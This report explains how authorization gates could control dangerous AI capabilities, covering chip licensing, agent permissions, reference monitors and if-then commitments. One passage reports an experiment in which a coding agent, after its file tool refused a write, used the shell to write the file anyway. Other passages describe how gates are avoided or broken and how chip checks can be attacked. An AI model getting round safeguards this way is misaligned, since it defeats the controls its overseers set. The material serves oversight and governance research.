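# Building Authorization Gates Before Dangerous AI Capabilities Exist

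## What is an authorization gate, and what makes one binding?

An authorization gate is a technical control that stops a system from doing something until someone with the authority to permit it approves. Banks use such gates to hold large payments until a manager signs, and operating systems use them to keep one user's programs out of another user's files. Developers and governments would not want everyone to have certain AI abilities, such as expert help with making biological weapons. Engineers and policy researchers now propose building gates for such abilities before they exist. Whether this works depends on whether the gate is binding, meaning that in practice it stops the use its builders meant to prevent, or makes that use much harder.

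AI gates can be placed at three points: chips, model access and agent permissions. A chip manufacturer could add offline licensing, under which a chip works at full strength only while it holds a valid signed licence. A model developer can open an ability to only some people, for example through a trusted access programme, where vetted users face fewer restrictions than the public. Whoever deploys an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, sending emails or running code) can limit the tools and credentials it receives.

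### The parts of a gate

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives a simple picture of a gate. An impenetrable wall surrounds each thing worth protecting, and a guard stands at its door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor carries, and opens the door only if the two match.

A gate can be described by four parts: the action it controls, a check that runs before the action, a key-holder and a default. The key-holder is the person, company, state or group that can open, close or change the gate. The default is what happens when nobody has given permission or the check breaks down. A gate that blocks the action in those cases is fail-closed. Suppose a firm's payment system allows an employee ten transfers a day, of up to 500 dollars each, to recipients on a list. The action is the transfer, and the check compares the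 amount, the recipient and the day's count with the rule. The finance director, who wrote the rule and can rewrite it, is the key-holder. If the server that stores the list goes down, a fail-closed system sends no money.

It can be hard to tell who holds the key to a gate. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara could access file X. Looking up O'Hara's own access isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the access list, or change who may change it. Similarly, an employee who can add names to the list of recipients has much more power than the 500-dollar cap suggests. One remedy is to split the key between two holders, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes, so that no single breach of trust opens the gate.

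The guard has two separate jobs: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which settles what that person or program may do. Of the dozen or so definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *authorization*, the closest to the sense needed here is verifying "that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. Permission for one action also doesn't carry over to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the case of an agent that may read a document but has no authority to send it to anyone. Authentication can also fail while authorization works correctly. If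 a thief logs in with the employee's password, the authorization check will allow the thief to do whatever the employee may do.

### Refusals, logs and promises

Several other AI safeguards look like gates but are not. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. From the outside, a refusal can be hard to tell from a closed gate, but it is only a tendency of the model, with no separate mechanism between the request and the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made models harder to trick, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

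When an agent behaves well, it can look as though a barrier is stopping it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, could reach a machine on an internal network. All three were connected to the same underlying model. When a script issued the commands in place of the model, a shell command (one typed directly to the operating system) got through under all three. When the model issued the commands, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in all five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's never tried. Someone who had watched only Claude Code might have concluded that something was blocking access, although nothing was. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

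Unlike a gate, monitoring acts only after the fact. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a permission system that can either block a task that lacks permission (enforcing mode) or log it for later examination (observe-only mode). Saltzer and Schroeder called the second approach compromise recording, and compared it to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still get the papers but the owner will see the damage. That may be enough if the owner can make the theft worthless, for example by replacing a stolen battle plan with a new one. It does not help much when the harm is immediate and permanent. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that the method suits computers, since a clever intruder can erase the traces.

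A written promise has no mechanism to stop the machines if a company trains past an agreed limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt "common limits" on their models. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a commitment may carry real weight, and a company might build a gate to keep it.

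### The reference monitor

The standard test of whether a gate deserves trust comes from the US Air Force. Around 1970, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write a program to seize data above their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the first program's user may do. One can draw the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and a permission such as "read" or "write" in each cell.

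Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any program that runs without it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

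A commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several teams had already broken in.

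Designers of AI agents have adopted the idea with little change. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends each tool call before it runs, works out what state it would produce, and then blocks or allows it. Li and colleagues apply Anderson's requirements to a popular alternative, writing the rules into the agent's instructions ("stay in this directory"). Such rules fail all three. The model may not follow them, hostile text in a document can override them, and nobody can verify their effect because it depends on the inner workings of a neural network. They argue that the check must be outside the model, but that this is not enough, because an outside check protects only the paths it covers.

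### Three design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, more as warnings than as strict rules. Three of them recur in every kind of AI gate.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its present task needs. It limits the damage that malice or error can do. Noyan tested it with office tasks at an invented company. Limiting an AI agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure created by giving it every available permission, with each permission weighted by how dangerous it was. Adding limits for each task raised that to 84.4%. But about one task in five then lacked some permission it needed, and a firm that has to step in that often will be tempted to loosen the rule.

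*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system starts from no access and names the conditions for granting it. This makes design mistakes easier to find, because a legitimate user who is wrongly denied access soon complains, while a missing prohibition can go unnoticed in normal use for years. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which lets nobody in from the street. A system that fails closed also denies access when something breaks. When Li and colleagues fed garbled, empty or missing replies to the AI models that approve actions for two coding agents, the agents' software blocked the action in all ten combinations, after one to three minutes of retries.

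*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also means that the result of an earlier check may no longer be valid. Suppose the employee queues a transfer on Friday and the finance director removes the recipient from the list on Monday morning. A system that checked only on Friday will still pay. Zhou and Zhang identify the same risk in AI agents, whose queued actions can remain pending after their approvals no longer apply.

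### Scope and rate limits

The payment rule limits both scope and rate. Its scope, the set of actions, data or users that the permission covers, is transfers of up to 500 dollars to recipients on the list. Its rate limit, a cap on how much someone may do in a given time, is ten transfers a day. Both are necessary, because scope alone would allow any number of 500-dollar payments and a rate limit alone would allow ten payments of any size to anyone. Together they limit losses to 5,000 dollars a day, or 15,000 in total if the firm takes three days to notice a thief. A payment outside the rule needs a separate approval, which Zhou and Zhang define as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the original grant.

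A limit of ten transfers has to specify whether a transfer that fails halfway counts. It does in *Agenra* (2026), an authorization system for AI agents, where each attempt that the monitor admits uses up quota even when its outcome is unknown. This prevents unlimited retries. It is harder to stop the employee from splitting a 2,000-dollar invoice into four payments, because each one is within the rule and passes the check. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. They also note that the permission labels in OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access between online services, are often too coarse to express a rule like the firm's. A label such as "files.read" doesn't specify permitted recipients or the number of uses.

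### How a gate stops binding

A gate is *broken* when someone unauthorised gets through it. The attacker may steal a credential, exploit a flaw or simply guess. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of guessing a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That may be enough to stop a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in under half a second. Whether a gate binds therefore depends on who is trying to pass it, since a state may quickly get through one that would stop an amateur.

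A gate is *avoided* when people or programs reach the capability by a path it does not cover, even if the gate itself works. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside its assigned folder. The model used the shell to write the file anyway in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the attempt. People can also avoid every control on a developer's own service by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard these models.

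A gate is *opened by its keeper* when the key-holder withdraws it, weakens it or approves requests by habit. This requires no attacker. A manager who faces forty payment exceptions a day will soon approve them unread, and the system will record forty valid authorizations. Keepers also change limits that become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August 2026 commentary, the blogger thezvi expects a leading AI company to modify a risk threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. That may be sensible in the particular case, but it means the limit holds only as long as its keeper agrees with it.

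A gate is *mis-set* when what it measures no longer tracks the danger. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. A measure can also become less accurate over time. Lawmakers have used training computation as a stand-in for a model's power, commonly with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A legal threshold only decides which models a rule covers, but a gate that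 relied on the same number could miss the same models. The "common limits" proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. As Kaplan notes, that score does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss those gains.

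## Why build the gate before the capability, and what are the risks of building early?

A gate can also be built too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that attempts to control technology tend to fail for this reason. Collingridge's dilemma is that people can still change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify the effort. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder as the technology becomes entrenched, because companies that have invested in it and people who have organised their work around it will defend it.

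Building a gate before the capability exists means acting on poor information because acting later would be harder. How worthwhile this is depends on how poor the information is and how quickly acting becomes harder.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments often caught up with a technology's risks, which is a better record than the dilemma suggests. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, for example, and the clean-up still made progress. But the article counts catching up late as a success only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. Regulators who fail to limit factory smoke can try again, but they may not get that chance after a pathogen is released.

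The article also finds that new technologies are easier to control than new mechanisms of harm. This supports building gates early, because some of the AI dangers that worry governments work through familiar mechanisms. A model that could help build a biological weapon would be new, but the harm such a weapon does is well understood. The article counts artificial intelligence as a whole among its hard cases, though, because the term covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" will probably restrict some it shouldn't. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) goes further and questions whether the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power still fit how technology develops.

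### Lead time

A company can build some gates in an afternoon by rewriting an AI agent's permissions, but a gate inside an AI chip requires a new chip, a factory run and then years of sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take about 4 more years before enough of the gated chips were in use. Together, the two stages would take about five and a half to eight years.

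AI abilities could change a great deal in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

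At that pace, 18 months is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Four years is a little over 13 doublings, a factor of about 10,000, before the four years of deployment begin. This assumes that the trend holds and that dangerous abilities grow in step with performance on METR's tasks. Nobody has observed the trend anywhere near the level the four-year figure implies, so that figure shows how much could change and is not a forecast.

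The argument relies on METR's estimates, which ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by rerunning the analysis without treating the human completion times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so 18 months would still contain at least four and a half doublings. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But at a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of growth. It remains untested whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

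Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious doubt, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months. That would be long enough to develop a chip on the fastest schedule, but would leave no time to deploy it. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that real-world ability is growing more slowly than benchmark performance and that builders have even more time.

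The pace could also increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index have been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025, for reasons that remain uncertain. The lead-time argument would still hold if progress slowed considerably, because even with a doubling time three times as long as METR found, five and a half years would contain six doublings.

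One alternative is to wait for a warning before building the gate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a possible alarm by combining many benchmarks into one capability score and simulating a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. Their method usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. Even an alarm that made no mistakes would not help much, because an 18-month engineering project would still start a few months into the acceleration.

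Chip gates face a second deadline. A handful of firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan, now make the most advanced chips, so a rule that binds those firms reaches nearly every new chip. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own industry. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want governments to start now, but because of the pace of AI itself. They cite an estimate that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. But acting hastily is also risky. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls push a rival country to develop its own chips sooner. A gate that foreign buyers dislike could have the same effect, leaving less time in which anyone can impose it.

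### The installed base

A newly designed gate does not cover the installed base, which is the stock of devices already sold and in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power on the day gated chips go on sale. Assume that the total triples every year (an illustrative figure), that every new chip has a working gate, and that no old chip wears out.

| Years after gating starts | Total compute | Ungated compute | Share covered | What the ungated chips can do, in units of starting-day compute |
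|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 67% | 600 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 89% | 3,600 |

Coverage rises quickly, to 89% after two years, but the 100 ungated units are still there. The last column shows that they also become more useful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years the ungated units could do what 3,600 units could have done at the start, which is four times what the world's 900 units could do with the old methods.

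The sixfold figure is much less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which shared a training recipe, to estimate how much capability comes from extra computation alone. They found a slope, k, of 0.168 points on their capability scale for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. The best models also improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their larger training runs explained, so the yearly saving is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate the slope, and the resulting savings ranged from 1-fold (no saving) to 50-fold. After two years, the 100-unit task could need anywhere from 0.04 to 100 units. The calculation also assumes that old chips benefit from new methods as much as new chips do, and that the saving is the same at every scale.

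The case for starting early does not depend on the exact figure. Units that exist before gating begins stay ungated, so if the stock triples each year, each year of delay triples the number of ungated units. A programme that starts a year late leaves 300 units ungated instead of 100.

How much the remaining old chips matter depends on the danger. If an ability is dangerous in itself, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the old chips' shrinking share of the world's compute is little comfort, because they will eventually be sufficient for the task. If the danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, as it may when attackers and defenders both use AI to search for software flaws, 11% of the world's compute is much less alarming than 100%. The old chips are also scattered among many owners, and an attacker would have to get enough chips working together.

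### Users and agreement

People resist losing what they already have. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how, once a technology is in use, economic and political interests become committed to keeping it, and those who want controls often lose the first round or two. Buyers of a chip with a built-in gate know what they are getting, but people who already own a chip without one may refuse an update that would restrict it.

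People may also agree to a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. In the payment example from the previous section, the firm's departments would probably accept a 500-dollar cap more readily before they knew which of them would need to make large transfers. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in AI. The closest support is Holden Karnofsky's argument in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same conditional rule, because the doubters expect it to require little more than some testing. However, those people disagree about when the rule will matter, not about whom it will burden.

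Many of those likely to lose from chip gates can already tell that they would. Ansari notes that a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would hold the power to disable chips remotely, and expects importing states to resist. The argument that agreement is easier to reach early is therefore weaker for chips than for abilities that nobody yet sells or depends on.

### Misjudging the threat

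Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, compared the debate about existential risk from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". An engineer working on jet safety in 1920 would have had only propeller aircraft to study, and might have spent years on the wrong part. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that technology can leap ahead. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, was one such leap, and another could leave only months to prepare. That is a good reason not to wait, but it doesn't answer LeCun's comparison, because a sudden leap also makes it harder to know in advance what to build.

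The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes that the most important risks may be ones that nobody is studying today, but it adds that foresight need not be perfect because many different threats call for the same protection. Strong security around a model's parameters, for example, helps whether a thief wants a weapon, a hacking tool or something no one has thought of. An early gate is therefore less risky when it controls something that most misuse requires, such as access to the model, than when it screens for one predicted kind of attack.

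Collingridge responded to ignorance by preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. As Genus and Stirling explain, he favoured low fixed costs, many small units over a few large ones, and mistakes that people can discover and repair quickly. He also listed signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A gate built into chips has all three. His advice therefore favours rules that a company can rewrite quickly over rules built into chips, although people usually cite him in favour of acting early.

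### Measuring the wrong thing

Even if the builders identify the right danger, the gate may measure it badly. If the computation needed to train a given ability falls sixfold each year, a gate set at 100 units will miss that ability two years later, when it needs only about 3. Lowering the limit to 3 would also catch a great many small, harmless projects. Ansari cites research showing that models far below the usual thresholds can still be dangerous, and that a limit low enough to stop them would disrupt many academic and business uses.

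Even if a gate held the size of training runs constant, AI capabilities could keep improving. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better algorithms alone could still add about 0.3 points a year, more than half the recent rate. Estimates of that contribution range from 0.1 to 0.5 points, and they assume that researchers would keep finding better methods without larger experiments.

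Developers can also increase AI capabilities in ways that a limit on single training runs does not cover, and Ansari lists several. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a narrower task, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. It could also let an existing model use more computation on each answer.

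Several proposals would keep the limit adjustable. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that meets regularly and lowers the computation limit whenever a model reaches a given score on broad ability tests with less computation than before. CNAS suggests that governments could change the rules on secure chips through a software update. These changes could correct a limit set at the wrong level, but they would not help if the gate measures the wrong thing. A gate that can only count operations cannot identify a small, cheap training run on pathogen data, whatever the limit. An adjustable gate also gives more power to whoever can adjust it.

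### Harmless users and idle gates

A gate that operates before the dangerous capability exists will produce only false alarms at first, because nobody it stops could have used that capability. During that period, it burdens only people who are doing something else.

In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls for controls on biological design tools and on systems that can act autonomously before malicious users arrive. But Frazier also thinks broad rules burden "boring AI" such as tutoring and appointment scheduling, and burden small firms most because large ones can afford compliance departments. Ansari likewise warns that established AI companies could capture the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

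The builders could install the gate and leave it open until someone needs it. That removes most of the burden on harmless users, but an unused gate may stop working without anyone noticing, and the engineers who understood it may leave. Gates built into hardware may also have cryptography that is impossible to update. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into secure processing hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. If a chip gate were first used ten years after it was built, its designers would have had to choose a method that was still secure by then.

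A gate can also be used for purposes other than the one it was built for. A government that can switch off chips to stop a weapons project can threaten to do so in a trade dispute, and Ansari reports warnings that oppressive officials could misuse even a register of who owns which chips. Any gate carries this risk, but building one early adds years in which it can be misused before the capability that justified it exists.

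Finally, a gate can make people feel safer than they are. Ansari argues that proposals which ignore determined attackers may create a "false sense of security" and delay sturdier measures. The installed-base calculation shows how accurate figures could have this effect. An official who reads that 89% of the world's compute is behind a gate may reasonably relax, even though the remaining 11% can do 36 times as much as it could two years earlier.

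### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is meant to let developers and regulators decide early without having to put every safeguard in place at once. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's version, a developer or regulator declares that if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that they will delay the model if necessary until it is.

The paper's detailed example of what Karnofsky calls a tripwire is a model's ability to advise someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That person might have a college education, 50,000 dollars and six months. Once a model can do this, its developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal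 it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it.

Tying the gate to a dangerous ability answers several of the objections to building early. Models that lack the ability remain unrestricted, so harmless users are little affected. Better algorithms do not make the trigger obsolete, because it does not depend on the computation behind the ability. However, someone has to detect the ability. The ideal test would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and a model may perform worse in a test than it would with better instructions or tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the safeguard compulsory when tests show the ability is near.

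The main weakness of if-then commitments is that they only promise a gate, so the trigger must go off early enough to leave time to build one. Suppose a chip gate takes 18 months to develop, METR's trend holds, and a certain time horizon marks the dangerous level. The trigger would then have to go off five doublings early, at one thirty-second of that level, and this would leave time only to finish the design, with no gated chips in use. Deployment would take another four years, which raises the warning needed to about 18 doublings. No test could plausibly distinguish a future danger from ordinary progress that far ahead. If-then commitments therefore suit safeguards that a developer can put in place within weeks or months, such as limits on who may use a model. Work on chip gates would have to start long before any trigger.

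Karnofsky's partial answer is that a company that expects the capability in a certain number of years can work backwards and hire the security staff it will need by then. This only helps if the company spends the money before the trigger, when the danger is still a forecast and competitors may be spending theirs on better models. He also accepts that early voluntary commitments may contain an escape clause that releases a company if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. He expects the approach to need regulation in the long run, because voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

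The companies that make these promises can also decide later what counts as reaching the trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, and that companies should act as though they had signed. The signatories would first have argued about whether coming close was enough to require a pause.

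## How would a gate built into an AI chip work?

Some parts of a chip gate already exist. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre AI chip, checks its own software when it starts, can prove its identity and counts the work it does. Nvidia built these functions to protect customers' data and help engineers find faults. Most proposals for chip gates repurpose these functions or add to them.

### What current chips already contain

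The checks use digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message, but cannot use it to produce a valid signature for a different message. The check fails if even one digit of the message is changed. The device that checks the signature therefore needs no secret and no internet connection.

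Ansari, drawing on a report by the think tank RAND, describes how Nvidia's H100 chip uses signatures to check its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture. These keys are the chip's hardware root of trust, which every later check relies on. When the chip powers on, a process called secure boot confirms that the firmware carries a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part report on governing AI chips, describe a companion feature called rollback protection, which blocks firmware older than a minimum version recorded in secure memory. Without it, an owner could escape a gate added in a firmware update by reinstalling an earlier version.

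With attestation, the chip instead signs a statement about itself, such as which firmware it is running, and someone outside checks the signature. An auditor could confirm this way that a chip still has its gate. As of 2025, though, the protected computing mode behind the H100's attestation did not support jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. Petrie and Aarne also point out that a trustworthy record of one piece of software does not prevent the owner from running another.

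Intel has already sold chips with locked circuits. Under its On Demand programme, some features of its Xeon server processors, such as accelerators for data analysis, stayed off until the customer bought a licence. Customers could pay once or pay by usage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, and many objected to paying again for circuits they already owned. Intel archived the programme's public code on 10 November 2025, TechSpot reports, and appears to have abandoned the programme. On Demand is a good precedent for the technique, but a poor guide to how popular a gate on an AI chip would be, because the gate would lock the chip's main function and Intel locked only optional extras.

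### Offline licensing

Offline licensing extends this idea to the whole chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, present it as an option for governments if the risks grow or if they have to deal with users they do not trust. Versions differ, but Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, and Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, between them describe these steps:

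1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and its owner sends the nonce to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the nonce, a budget of operations and an expiry date.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it generated.
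4. The chip counts its operations against the budget.
5. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The nonce prevents the owner from using one licence twice or copying it to other chips. The expiry date prevents an owner who expects a refusal from saving up unused operations, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot set back.

The scheme is fail-closed because a licence can run out without any signal reaching the chip. As Petrie explains, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. In the RAND design, a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so its owner can still test it and load a new licence. A hundred thousand unlicensed chips would have the combined speed of a thousand licensed ones.

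Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so a 30-day licence for full-speed use would cover about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 39,000 such licences, enough to run 39,000 chips for one month or 13,000 chips for three. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, however. If they worked at 40% of full speed (an illustrative figure), each licence would expire with most of its allowance unused, and the run would need about 96,000 licences. The authority would also have to define an operation. Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, and at that speed it would use up the same licence in 15 days.

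Al Ramiah and colleagues expect licensing to ensure that nobody can carry out a training run above a certain scale without fresh approval. Whether it does depends on how many operations each licence allows. With 10²⁰ operations per licence, a chip would run for about 28 hours, and 39,000 chips would need 26 rounds of licences to complete the 10²⁶ run. But a company using 39,000 chips at full speed to answer customers' questions would need renewals just as often. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for customers and 20% for training, when the whole data centre is training one model. Counting each chip's operations would not expose the lie, so the authority would need another way to find out what each renewal was for.

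### Adapted performance counters

The cheapest way to meter a chip is to use the counters it already has. According to Ansari, the H100 records its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. Designers would add logic that compares a count with a maximum set by the licence.

Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so anyone who gains control of the firmware may be able to falsify the count. Even if a regulator issued the licences, the manufacturer could remove the licence requirement by signing new firmware, because secure boot accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest design against a determined adversary, but suitable for near-term domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate.

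### Embedded off-switches

If a chip relies on a single check, attackers only have to defeat that one. For example, they can sometimes get past secure boot by disturbing the power supply at the instant the chip checks a signature. Petrie therefore proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block would make its own check and control a circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data.

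Each block keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. The block's circuit doesn't work when the allowance is zero. Faults in any part of the chip would spoil the overall calculation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control.

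The blocks take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Each block also generates its own 128-bit nonce. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block gets two licences a day for five years, or nearly 4 trillion licences in total. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so even then the chance that a new nonce matches one from any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁶.

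Operating the system would be harder than fitting it on the chip. The 39,000 chips in the earlier example would contain 390 million blocks, and each block would need a licence at every renewal. An authority that could sign 10,000 licences a second would take almost 11 hours to issue them all. Since the allowances start at zero, a chip that lost power would need a new licence for every block before it could resume work.

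Thousands of blocks protect well against attacks that work on one block at a time, but they do not help if every block has the same flaw, or if a thief obtains the private key and can sign licences that every block will accept. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, and several kinds of block on each chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy, and each licence must contain 50 bits that the block chooses at random. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an owner who had kept them all would know at most half of the bits. To forge a licence, the owner would have to guess about 25 bits, which would take about a year at one attempt a second.

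### flexHEG

A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is meant to control what a chip computes as well as how much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions and block any that break a rule. If sensors detect an intrusion, a separate mechanism erases the device's secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

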